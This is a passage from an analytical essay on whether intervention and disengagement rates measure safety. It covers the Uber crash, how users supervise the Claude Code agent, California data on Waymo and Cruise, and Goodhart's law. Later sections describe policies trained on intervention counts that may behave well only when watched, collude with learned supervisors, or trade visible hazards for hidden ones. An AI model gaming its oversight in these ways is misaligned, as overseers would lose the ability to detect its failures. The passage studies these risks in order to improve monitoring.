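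If Uber's cars came anywhere near their goal, their figure had improved roughly tenfold in a year. In September and October of that year, 2017, Uber went from two people in each car to one. The remaining operator took over the second person's job of recording events, using a tablet instead of a laptop. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars. Morris (2018) wrote in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that Uber made the change despite some employees' safety concerns. With one fewer person watching the road, some of the fall in takeovers could have come from missed hazards, though the published figures don't show whether any did.

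The programme was under pressure to look good. Former employees told Wired that managers wanted operators to "crush miles". Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the programme and was due to visit. Boing Boing (2018) quoted the New York Times as reporting that the Arizona team wanted to give him a ride without human intervention. In *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort cited employees and documents saying that Uber had switched off emergency braking partly to impress him. This is compatible with Uber's explanation about false alarms, since sudden stops would also have spoiled the ride. These reports aren't evidence that managers told operators not to intervene in dangerous situations.

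Other records contained warnings. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, told senior managers by email that a car had been "damaged nearly every other day" in February. According to Fortune (2018), he blamed most of the accidents on poor behaviour by operators or the technology. He also urged the company to put a second operator back in every car.

### Supervising software agents

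People also supervise AI agents that do computer work such as writing and running code, including Anthropic's Claude Code. It originally asked the user to approve each action by default, but users could choose to approve actions automatically and interrupt when something looked wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 used it in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) for people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent for more experienced users.

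Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. A beginner who reviews each step before it runs can reject a bad action at the prompt, and so rarely needs to interrupt. In a hypothetical example, a beginner rejects six actions and interrupts twice over 100 turns. Later, the same person approves everything automatically and interrupts six times over 100 turns. The interruption rate has tripled, even though the agent is the same and total interventions have fallen from eight to six.

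Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. Many interruptions have little to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user had enough help to continue alone. Claude classified the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

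Anthropic's own staff showed the opposite trend. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The success rate is a separate measure and supports the view that the agent improved, but it doesn't show how many harmful actions the staff overlooked.

Anthropic took the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users were actively monitoring the agent. This is plausible, but a user who interrupts more often may still miss most of what matters. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of what people catch at approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the testers didn't know which behaviour Anthropic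 was measuring.

Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. People who got through that many prompts may have been less careful from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. The testers also had less to lose in an artificial environment than on their own projects.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic checker, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, the experiment shows why the approval rate alone is hard to interpret. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but a careful reviewer might do the same, since most requests are probably harmless. The 3 per cent rejection rate doesn't show how many of the approved commands are dangerous. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the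 agent presents for approval, so they seem to scrutinise some of its requests.

### Would better supervisors solve the problem?

One objection is that Vasquez was watching television, and that companies can train, monitor and rotate their operators. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car. It installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift and required a break after two.

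These measures deal with different causes. The camera would probably have caught Vasquez, whose longest glances lasted far more than a few seconds. Uber already had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found that 18 operators had broken its phone policy, and it caught most of them by reviewing recordings after someone reported a possible violation. A gaze monitor doesn't help if the operator watches the road but trusts the car too much.

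Training alone wasn't enough. Vasquez had completed a three-week programme with practice on a closed course where motorised dummies stepped into the road, and the NTSB ruled out inadequate knowledge of the system as a factor. Rotation wouldn't have helped that night either, because she had been driving for only about 45 minutes.

A second person could help a great deal. If each of two people independently catches a share $d$ of hazards, together they catch

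$$1-(1-d)^2$$

which is 96 per cent when $d$ is 0.8. In practice they can both be complacent, or both fail to see the same pedestrian in the dark. But a companion may also make each of them more attentive. Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photographs on their phones told Wired that they wouldn't have done it with someone else in the car.

The NTSB's report gives no figures for how many more hazards any of these measures would catch. Even Waymo's trained operators in Phoenix prevented only about 59 per cent of potential contacts, mainly because they could do little to avoid being bumped from behind. Better supervision makes testing safer, but it can also raise the takeover rate even if the policy hasn't changed.

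### Measuring what supervisors miss

Researchers can measure $d$ by planting faults, as Jiang and colleagues did with their stuck robots and Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. A company testing cars could do this in a driving simulator by making the car ignore a pedestrian or drift towards a lorry, then counting how often its operators took over in time.

The faults need to be rare, because frequent ones would keep the operators more alert than they are on the road. Showing each person only one fault, as Anthropic did, avoids this but requires many people. With 1,053 testers, Anthropic could estimate the true share of faults caught at roughly 12 to 16 per cent. If a company tested 30 operators once each and 27 caught the fault, the true share could be from about 73 to 98 per cent. Operators who know they are in a simulator may also watch more closely than usual, or less closely because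 nobody can get hurt.

Because $d$ varies with the type of hazard, researchers need a separate figure for each type. If $c_j$ is the number of takeovers that prevented harm from hazards of type $j$, and $d_j$ is the share of that type that supervisors catch, then the estimated number of harmful events that the policy would have caused alone is

$$\hat H = \sum_j \frac{c_j}{d_j}$$

If supervisors catch 80 per cent of one type of harmful event, eight such takeovers imply that about 10 events occurred. For a type they catch 10 per cent of the time, a single takeover also implies about 10, but an estimate based on one takeover is very uncertain.

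Where nobody has planted the faults, a second, independent check can help. Suppose a supervisor catches $n_1$ hazards, a second checker catches $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in the same way, and the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Anthropic's experiment can be used to test this formula because the true number of dangerous commands, 1,053, is known. The testers caught 143 of them, the automatic checker caught 937, and 137 were caught by both. The formula gives a total of 978, which is too low because the commands the testers caught were also easier than average for the checker to catch. The error would be much larger if many hazards were nearly invisible to both. And if supervisors never catch a certain type of hazard, so that $c_j$ and $d_j$ are both zero, no correction to the takeover count can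 recover it.

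## Do lower rates go with fewer crashes?

The evidence from California is mixed. Most researchers who studied the state's data counted crashes and disengagements, or sorted disengagements by cause, but didn't test whether cars with a lower disengagement rate crash less often per mile on similar roads.

### What researchers did with the reports

The main studies are by Dixit and colleagues (2016), Favarò and colleagues (2018), Banerjee and colleagues (2018), and Boggs and colleagues (2020). *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) and *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) review this work. The US Department of Transportation published its own study, *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024).

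| Study | Data | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | September 2014 to November 2015 | Correlated miles, disengagements and crashes | Crashes rose with miles driven |
| Favarò and colleagues | September 2014 to January 2017 | Compared totals and trends | One crash per 178 disengagements |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 2014 to 2016, with 42 crashes | Related the disengagement rate to cumulative miles | The rate fell as miles accumulated |
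| Boggs and colleagues | September 2014 to November 2018, with 124 crashes and 159,840 disengagements | Modelled who started 5,731 of the disengagements | Planning faults were the most common cause, at 35% |
| Khan and colleagues | 14,778 disengagements from the 2022 and 2023 reports | Sorted the written descriptions by cause | Prediction errors were the most common cause, at about 24% |

Khan and colleagues planned to link the causes of disengagements to crashes, but left this to later papers. Even basic facts are sometimes unclear. Khan and colleagues report that human drivers started 75 per cent of the 5,731 disengagements in the Boggs study, while Song and colleagues put the figure at 25 per cent.

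*Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) still repeats the ratio of one crash to 178 disengagements as a general finding. The same paragraph mentions over 160,000 disengagements and over 100 crash reports, which suggest a ratio nearer one to 1,500. The totals in the Boggs study give one crash per 1,289 disengagements, but two companies filed about 147,000 of the disengagement reports, and without these the ratio is roughly one to 104. Because excluding two companies changes the ratio twelvefold, it isn't a general property of self-driving cars.

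Most crashes involve no disengagement, so the ratio is not the chance that a disengagement ends in a crash. Song and colleagues studied 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself, and only 24 per cent of the reports mentioned a disengagement. The autonomous car was standing still in 41 per cent of the 168 crashes, and 62 per cent of the 168 were rear-end collisions.

When a disengagement appeared in one of these crash reports, the next event was a collision 68 per cent of the time. The sample contains only crashes, so this figure is not the share of all disengagements that lead to collisions.

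A policy can contribute to a crash even when another driver is legally at fault, for example by braking hard for no reason and getting hit from behind. The California State Assembly describes a federal investigation of Cruise over this behaviour, which ended after Cruise recalled and corrected its software. *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) reports that other road users caused 93.7 per cent of the accidents, but because a large share of crashes are rear-end collisions, this figure doesn't rule out that the policy contributed to some of them.

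### More miles, more of everything

A company that drives more will usually have more disengagements and more crashes, even if the two rates are unrelated. Suppose each company drives $m$ miles, with $r$ disengagements and $c$ crashes per mile. Its totals are $D = rm$ and $C = cm$. If $r$, $c$ and $m$ vary independently between companies, the correlation between the logarithms of the totals is

$$\operatorname{corr}(\log D, \log C) = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_m^2+\sigma_r^2)(\sigma_m^2+\sigma_c^2)}}$$

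where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of that quantity. Mileage varies enormously, because some companies drive millions of miles and others a few hundred. With invented values of 1.5 for $\sigma_m$ and 0.5 for the other two, the correlation is 0.9, although a company's disengagement rate reveals nothing about its crash rate.

The same problem affects comparisons between months. Dixit and colleagues found that months with many automatic disengagements also had many manual ones, and took this as a sign of how much drivers trusted the cars. But both counts would also rise in months when the cars drove more, even if trust stayed the same.

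*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided counts of reported incidents from December 2020 to November 2024 by the miles listed in California's disengagement reports. The raw count and the rate per mile moved in different directions. Neither trend was statistically significant, but the paper suggests that the incident counts are explained by more driving rather than greater danger.

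In Song and colleagues' data, 2019 accounted for 43 per cent of the crashes and 43 per cent of the miles, so crashes per mile were about the same that year as in the previous four years combined. Waymo and Cruise drove 90 per cent of the miles, and both had greatly cut their disengagement rates by then. If lower disengagement rates meant proportionally fewer crashes, crashes per mile should have fallen too. They may still have fallen within each company, because Cruise crashed more often per mile than Waymo and its growing share of the driving would have raised the combined rate.

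Disengagement and crash rates moved in opposite directions in 2018. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved, while *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* reports that crashes per mile across all companies nearly tripled.

Statewide disengagement rates are no more reliable as a guide. The yearly totals in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) work out to 157 miles per disengagement in 2019, 869 in 2021 and 615 in 2022. Apple filed 73 per cent of the 2022 reports, according to Khan and colleagues, so its testing or way of counting could by itself have moved the statewide average.

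It makes more sense to compare rates company by company. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, give disengagement rates that can be set beside Song and colleagues' crash rates:

| Per million miles | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements, December 2017 to November 2019 | 83 | 120 |
| Crashes, 2015 to 2019 | 15 | 67 |

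Waymo had both a lower disengagement rate and a lower crash rate than Cruise. But Cruise disengaged only 1.4 times as often as Waymo and crashed 4.5 times as often. Cruise's driving on San Francisco streets could explain much of the difference in crashes. Data from two companies, covering periods that only partly overlap, can't establish a general relationship. Both crash rates are also for cars with safety drivers.

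### Waymo's bad year

The two companies' later figures diverged sharply. The 2020 figures come from *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021), and the 2021 figures come from the trade publication Inside Autonomous Vehicles.

| Reporting year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |
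| 2021 | about 8,000 | about 41,700 |
| 2022 | about 17,000 | about 96,000 |

Waymo's disengagement rate rose almost fourfold between 2020 and 2021, from 21 disengagements in about 629,000 miles to roughly 290 in 2.3 million miles, which is too large an increase to be due to chance.

Waymo had made at least two changes. It had introduced its fifth-generation driving system in San Francisco on a new vehicle, the Jaguar I-PACE (Waymo, 2022), and it had expanded its testing there (Waymo, 2021). In *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022), Templeton relays Waymo's explanation that the new vehicle caused the drop and adds that San Francisco's harder streets may have contributed. Because Waymo made both changes together, its published figures don't show how much of the drop came from each.

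Templeton also notes that Waymo reported 23 collisions in San Francisco that year, all minor. That is about 10 per million Californian test miles, compared with 15 per million from 2015 to 2019. The comparison is rough, since the 23 may not include collisions elsewhere in the state, but there is no sign that crashes rose with disengagements.

Waymo started running cars without drivers in San Francisco in 2022. By Waymo's own figures, its driverless cars there have since had 0.77 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with its benchmark of 7.47 for human drivers. Someone forecasting driverless safety from the 2021 disengagement rate would have expected a much higher crash rate.

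Waymo's case shows that a company's disengagement rate can get much worse shortly before it begins a driverless service with a low injury rate. The extra takeovers in 2021 were not necessarily false alarms. Some may have exposed real faults in the new system, which Waymo then fixed before removing the drivers. The driverless cars also ran later software.

### Cruise's good year

For 2022, Cruise reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles with safety drivers. A count of nine is compatible with a true average of about 50,000 to 210,000 miles per disengagement, but even the low end is three times Waymo's figure for that year.

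In August 2023, Cruise's driverless cars blocked emergency responders and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet. In a crash on 2 October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. According to the State Assembly, the car had stopped and then moved again. Cruise lost its driverless permits and never got them back.

The supervised miles driven in 2022 could hardly have revealed this fault. If the car had hit someone, a safety driver would almost certainly have kept it where it was, so the policy would have had no chance to make the second mistake. A frozen car is also much less of a problem with a driver on board, who can take over and drive on. California's rule didn't necessarily count such a takeover as a disengagement.

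Driverless test miles weren't much more informative. Juliussen (2024) explains in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* that disengagements in these cars come only from hardware and software problems, and that companies report few of them. If the software doesn't detect that the car is driving dangerously, there may be no disengagement to report.

The Cruise crash shows that a car can have an excellent disengagement rate under supervision and still have a serious fault in what it does alone. It doesn't show that Cruise had undercounted its disengagements. One crash also isn't enough to establish a crash rate, and another driver's actions started this one. The loss of the permits doesn't measure how safely the cars drove, because the DMV also acted after claims that Cruise had misrepresented what happened.

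*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) mentions a more direct comparison, by Chen and Shladover (2024), of crash rates for supervised autonomous cars, driverless Waymo cars, driverless Cruise cars and Uber drivers in San Francisco. Limiting the comparison to one city removes much of the difference in exposure, and using crash rates avoids having to infer crashes from disengagements.

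### Can a falling trend be extended?

Software engineers have long used reliability growth models to predict how often a program will fail as they find and fix its faults. Hong and colleagues applied several of them to disengagements. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the expected number of disengagements per thousand miles at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{\theta_2}{1+\theta_1\theta_2 t}$$

where $\theta_2$ is the rate at the start and $\theta_1$ controls how quickly it falls. Both are positive, so the rate can only go down. The model can't represent an update that makes the car worse. Hong and colleagues also fitted more flexible curves, which can follow a rise, but only once it shows up in the data.

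Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against using such forecasts to decide whether a car is safe enough, even when the forecasts have been accurate. In earlier work, they fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, checked the forecasts against what happened next, and corrected the models for their past errors. They found this method useful for planning road tests.

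They argue that needless takeovers and missed hazards make disengagements a noisy record of danger, however well a model predicts them. They also argue that even if every disengagement were a dangerous failure, a falling trend wouldn't mean that every update is an improvement. The forecast that matters for safety is for the latest version, which has the least driving behind it. If an update makes the car much worse, the model can't detect this until failures start to occur sooner than expected.

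In an invented example, the trend points to one dangerous failure every 100,000 miles, but the latest update has raised the true rate to one every 20,000. If the company drives the new version for 10,000 miles, it has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failures, compared with 90 per cent if the rate were still one every 100,000. A test without failures is therefore only weak evidence that the trend has continued.

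Waymo's disengagement rate rose in 2021, breaking the earlier trend, though its cars did not necessarily become less safe. At the 2020 rate, Waymo would have had fewer than 80 disengagements over 2.3 million miles, but it reported nearly four times as many.

Zhao and colleagues accept some uses of trends. A company could try to show that each update makes hazardous failures rarer, for instance by testing it in simulators and on a library of past problems before release. It could also use a forecast as one input to a more cautious statistical assessment. For that, it would have to remove needless takeovers from the log, add the hazards that nobody noticed, and check that the growth model's predictions made with 99 per cent confidence are right about 99 per cent of the time. Researchers have rarely tested growth models at such high levels of confidence.

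### Turning disengagements into crashes

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, try to calculate a crash rate directly from Waymo's disengagement rate. They start from one disengagement every 60,000 miles and assume that 2 to 8 per cent of critical disengagements would have ended in a collision without the driver. If $p$ is that share, then

$$\text{miles per crash} = \frac{\text{miles per disengagement}}{p}$$

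This gives one potential crash every 750,000 to 3 million miles. The comparison rate for human drivers is 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 476,000 miles. By these figures, Waymo's cars would be safer than human drivers.

The result depends almost entirely on $p$. Chen and colleagues attribute their range for $p$ to unnamed industry estimates based on Waymo's simulations. They don't define a critical disengagement, and they apply the percentage to all reported disengagements. Google's early simulations gave about one in five for takeovers by the driver, a ratio that *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also cites. At 60,000 miles per disengagement, Waymo does worse than human drivers in this comparison once $p$ exceeds 12.6 per cent.

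The starting figure is wrong as well. Chen and colleagues list 7.14 million test miles for Waymo and 2.08 million for Cruise in 2023, which add up to 9.22 million. But The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) gives the DMV's total for all companies as 9,068,861. Their table also has Waymo improving to 36,908 miles per disengagement in 2021, the year in which its figure actually dropped to about 8,000. Replacing 60,000 with Waymo's 2022 figure of about 17,000 changes the answer:

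| Share that would end in a crash | Miles per crash, from 60,000 per disengagement | Miles per crash, from 17,000 per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,000,000 | 850,000 |
| 8% | 750,000 | 212,500 |
| 20% | 300,000 | 85,000 |

The estimates range from about six times as good as the human figure to more than five times as bad. None is a sound estimate of Waymo's safety, because $p$ must come from the same cars, roads and definition of a disengagement as the rate it multiplies.

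The formula also leaves out crashes that happen despite the supervisor. In the Phoenix data from Schwall and colleagues, the 29 simulated contacts amount to one every 210,000 miles, and adding the 18 actual contacts raises the rate to one every 130,000 miles. Many of these contacts were light bumps that no police report would record, so comparing either figure with police-reported crashes would make the cars look less safe than they are.

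### When a fall is good evidence

A large fall within one fleet is some evidence of improvement if the roads, the reporting rules and the supervisors stay the same. By the earlier formula $h = pI/d$, the hazard rate $h$ depends on the intervention rate $I$, the share $p$ of takeovers that prevent harm and the share $d$ of hazards that supervisors catch. Between an old version of the policy and a new one,

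$$\frac{h_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{old}}} = \frac{I_{\text{new}}}{I_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{d_{\text{old}}}{d_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose supervisors have become so relaxed that the share of hazards they catch, $d$, has halved, and the share of takeovers that prevented harm, $p$, has doubled. The hazard rate has then dropped by 60 per cent if the intervention rate has fallen tenfold, but has doubled if the intervention rate has only halved. The size of the fall therefore matters, as does any evidence that $p$ and $d$ have stayed roughly constant.

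Cruise's disengagement rate in early testing may well have fallen because its system improved. Harris reports that the rate went from over 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under 3 in September 2016. The starting figure is shaky because Cruise drove less than five miles that June and so had only two or three disengagements. Even allowing for chance, the rate must have fallen several-fold, and easier streets or more trusting drivers are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

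Cruise's record also provides some evidence that lower disengagement rates go with fewer crashes. In 2017 it had one disengagement every 1,214 miles and 22 minor crashes, or one every 5,985 miles, according to The Robot Report. Over the next two years, it had one disengagement every 8,300 miles, according to Hong and colleagues' data. Subtracting the 2017 crashes and miles from Song and colleagues' totals leaves roughly one crash every 17,000 miles, and nearly all the remaining miles were driven in those two years. Disengagements per mile fell about sevenfold and crashes per mile about threefold. The true fall in crashes may be smaller, since the 22 might include some that happened while a person was driving, which Song and colleagues excluded.

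Within one company and one city, disengagement and crash rates fell together during a period of rapid progress. But at three disengagements per 1,000 miles, Cruise's cars still needed a takeover about every 330 miles, so they were far from ready to drive alone.

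## What happens when a policy is trained to lower the rate it is judged by?

Engineers who study takeovers and fix their causes lower the intervention rate indirectly. Some researchers target the rate directly by training the policy on the interventions themselves, so that it learns to avoid them. If they then judge the policy by its intervention rate, they mainly learn whether the training worked. Whether the policy is also safer depends on how it came to need fewer takeovers.

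### Interventions as a training signal

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to teach a small electric car to follow its lane along 250 metres of private road. The car earned a reward equal to its forward speed until the safety driver took over, which ended the attempt. Speed added up over time is distance, so the training aimed to maximise the distance driven before a takeover. The paper reports its results in metres per disengagement, which is almost the same quantity, except that training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. A car that only drove straight ahead went 22.7 metres per disengagement, and one with 37 minutes of training went 143.2. The best version covered the whole route without a disengagement after 15 minutes of training.

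Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, trained a small wheeled robot to drive along sidewalks. A person followed it with a remote control and disengaged it whenever it hit something or strayed into the street or a driveway, which happened 1,926 times in 17.4 kilometres. From these data, a neural network learned to predict the chance of a disengagement from the camera image and a planned sequence of steering actions. The robot then chose the sequence with the lowest cost:

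$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \left(\hat d_{t+h} + \alpha\,\lVert a_{t+h}-g\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\hat d_{t+h}$ is the predicted chance of being disengaged $h$ steps ahead, $a_{t+h}$ is the steering action, $g$ is the desired heading, and $\alpha$ sets how much the heading matters. The test route had no junctions, so the team set $\alpha$ to zero, which left only the predicted disengagements. The team measured performance only by the average distance until disengagement. On sidewalks it had not seen, the robot averaged 87.5 metres, compared with 13.4 for a policy that imitated people and 2.0 for the team's version of Kendall and colleagues' method.

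Kahn and colleagues assume that a robot that avoids disengagements will also do what its users want. This isn't literally true, since a robot that never moves might never need a takeover. Neither policy could succeed by standing still, because Kendall and colleagues' car earned no reward while stopped, and Kahn and colleagues' policy controlled only the sidewalk robot's steering.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, removed every other source of reward:

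$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the supervisor intervenes right after step } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They reason that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. When a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the timing shows that something went wrong earlier, even though the braking doesn't show the car how to drive. On a real robot arm supervised by a person, the method learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after 20 minutes. The main results are success rates and task scores, so performance is measured by something other than the training target.

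Current methods vary. *UniIntervene* states its objective as the task reward minus a penalty for each human intervention. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, a study by Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, also penalise the steps leading up to an intervention:

$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda\rho^{\,i}, \qquad i = 0,\dots,I-1$$

where $t$ is the last step before the takeover, $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, and $\rho$ makes it shrink for earlier steps, which are less likely to be to blame. Only the first few interventions in an episode count, and the team kept $\lambda$ small enough for the task reward to dominate. They judged the policies by their success from 50 preset starting positions.

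Other methods use interventions without penalising them. Teegavarapu and colleagues give a bonus for steps under human control. Zhao and colleagues, who wrote the step-by-step procedure for robot operators, train on a task reward and keep the policy close to the human corrections. *ReF-HIL* (2026) mentions further variants, including methods that choose conservative actions to make an intervention less likely. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a method that has no reward function and learns only from what people do when they take over.

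| Method | What training rewards | Main results reported | Same quantity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | Distance before a takeover | Metres per disengagement | Yes |
| Kahn and colleagues | A low predicted chance of disengagement | Metres until disengagement | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | No intervention after each step | Task success or score | No |
| *UniIntervene* | Task reward minus a penalty for interventions | Task success and intervention rate | Partly |
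| Iavorskaia and colleagues | Task reward minus a penalty before interventions | Task success | No |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues | Task reward plus a bonus during interventions | Task success and human effort | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Task reward, staying close to human corrections | Task success and intervention ratio | No |

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, each of which can affect the intervention rate. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four.

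Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy, the quantity people measure, is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. When the proxy is an intervention count, much of the mismatch is luck. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good versions of a driving policy, each of which would average ten takeovers over many runs of the test route. If each version is tested once, the best will typically have about five takeovers by chance, and the team may think it has halved the rate. Kendall and colleagues reported the best performance of each type of model on a single short road, so their figures probably make the policies look somewhat better than they are. Testing the chosen version again would correct this.

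In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the usual range fails at the extremes. Among cars that keep drifting off the road, fewer takeovers almost certainly mean better driving. But a car with hardly any takeovers may be unusual in some other way, such as creeping along at walking pace or making only mistakes that supervisors overlook.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Poor perception can make a car drive both jerkily and dangerously, and the jerkiness alarms the person in the driver's seat, who may then take over. Training that only smooths the car's movements would reduce takeovers, but the car would still fail to see the same things.

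In adversarial Goodhart, someone or something games the proxy. A company can do this by moving its difficult tests to another state, and a policy could do it by driving carefully only when its supervisor is watching. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described the models in its own experiments as too weak for adversarial strategies, but said that later systems might well become capable of them. Replacing the human supervisor with a learned one creates another way to game the proxy. In *UniIntervene++*, a second agent learns alongside the policy and decides when to intervene, how to correct the robot and when to hand back control. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems that exploited their training, warns that models trained together may collude to raise their reward. *UniIntervene++* keeps a human as a backstop, which should help with any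 failure that a person can see.

How much damage this does depends on the size of the mismatch. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* uses a simple model,

$$M = G + \xi$$

where $M$ is the measure, $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between them. If $\xi$ follows a normal distribution, choosing the highest $M$ brings less improvement in $G$ than expected, but does little harm. If extreme values of $\xi$ are common enough, compared with those of $G$, the highest values of $M$ go with lower values of $G$. For interventions, $M$ could be the safety that a low rate suggests and $G$ the policy's true safety. The dangerous case is then one in which a few possible policies look far safer than they are, because a thorough search for the lowest rate will tend to find them.

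### How training can lower the rate

The policy may get better at driving. When bad driving prompts the takeovers, learning to avoid them is mostly learning to drive well. For example, Kahn and colleagues' robot steered past a parked bicycle and through sun glare in places where the policy trained by imitation crashed.

A policy can also lower its takeover rate by avoiding difficult situations. Kendall and colleagues point out that, with their reward, a car might avoid hard manoeuvres such as right turns in Britain, which cross oncoming traffic. Avoiding them isn't dangerous in itself, but the car's takeover rate would then be little evidence of how it would cope on routes that require right turns, and passengers will eventually want to take such routes.

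The supervisor's preferences also affect what the policy learns. Teegavarapu and colleagues observed impatience in people supervising robot arms. In a method like *RLIF*, this impatience helps by stopping a motionless robot from getting a perfect score, but it also penalises useful pauses. If an arm stops whenever a person's hand comes near, and the operator mistakes this for a stall and steps in, the policy is penalised for pausing and learns to keep moving. The intervention rate falls and the task gets done faster, but the arm is more dangerous to work beside.

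Finally, the policy may come to make errors that the supervisor can't see.

### Trading visible hazards for hidden ones

Suppose a car creates two kinds of hazard. Drifting towards the kerb is a visible one, and the supervisor catches 95 per cent of these. Passing a parked van too fast to stop for a child behind it is a hidden one. The ride feels smooth and there is almost never a child, so the supervisor catches only 5 per cent. In the simplest version of the example, every takeover prevents one harmful event and every uncaught hazard causes one. The numbers, all invented, are per 1,000 miles:

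| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible hazards | 2 | 0.2 |
| Hidden hazards | 1 | 3.5 |
| Interventions | 1.95 | 0.365 |
| Harmful events with no supervisor | 3 | 3.7 |
| Harmful events under supervision | 1.05 | 3.335 |

Interventions have fallen by 81 per cent, but the policy would do more harm without a supervisor, and testing it is now three times as dangerous. The supervisor is as attentive as before but now catches about 10 per cent of all hazards instead of 65 per cent.

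These numbers aren't a delicate coincidence. Suppose training removes $a$ visible hazards and adds $b$ hidden ones. The intervention rate falls as long as $0.05b < 0.95a$, so that $b < 19a$. The policy becomes more dangerous on its own if $b > a$. The intervention rate therefore points in the wrong direction whenever

$$a < b < 19a$$

In the example, $a$ is 1.8 and $b$ is 2.5. Harm under supervision starts to rise at a much lower value of $b$, once $b$ exceeds $a/19$. If $b$ were 1, unsupervised harm would fall from 3 to 2.2 events per 1,000 miles, but harm under supervision would rise from 1.05 to 1.91.

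Training would have this effect only if supervisors consistently missed some kinds of hazard, which is plausible for failures inside the software that they can't see. If they missed hazards at random, removing hazards of any kind would lower the rate equally well.

There would also have to be some behaviour that removes visible hazards while adding hidden ones. A penalty for interventions doesn't by itself encourage hidden hazards, since each still has a 5 per cent chance of causing a takeover. But a car can avoid alarming its driver by driving smoothly past parked vans instead of braking sharply beside each one. Uber's engineers made a similar trade by hand when they added the one-second braking delay to the car that crashed in Tempe. However, if both kinds of hazard come from poor perception, training that improves perception will reduce both.

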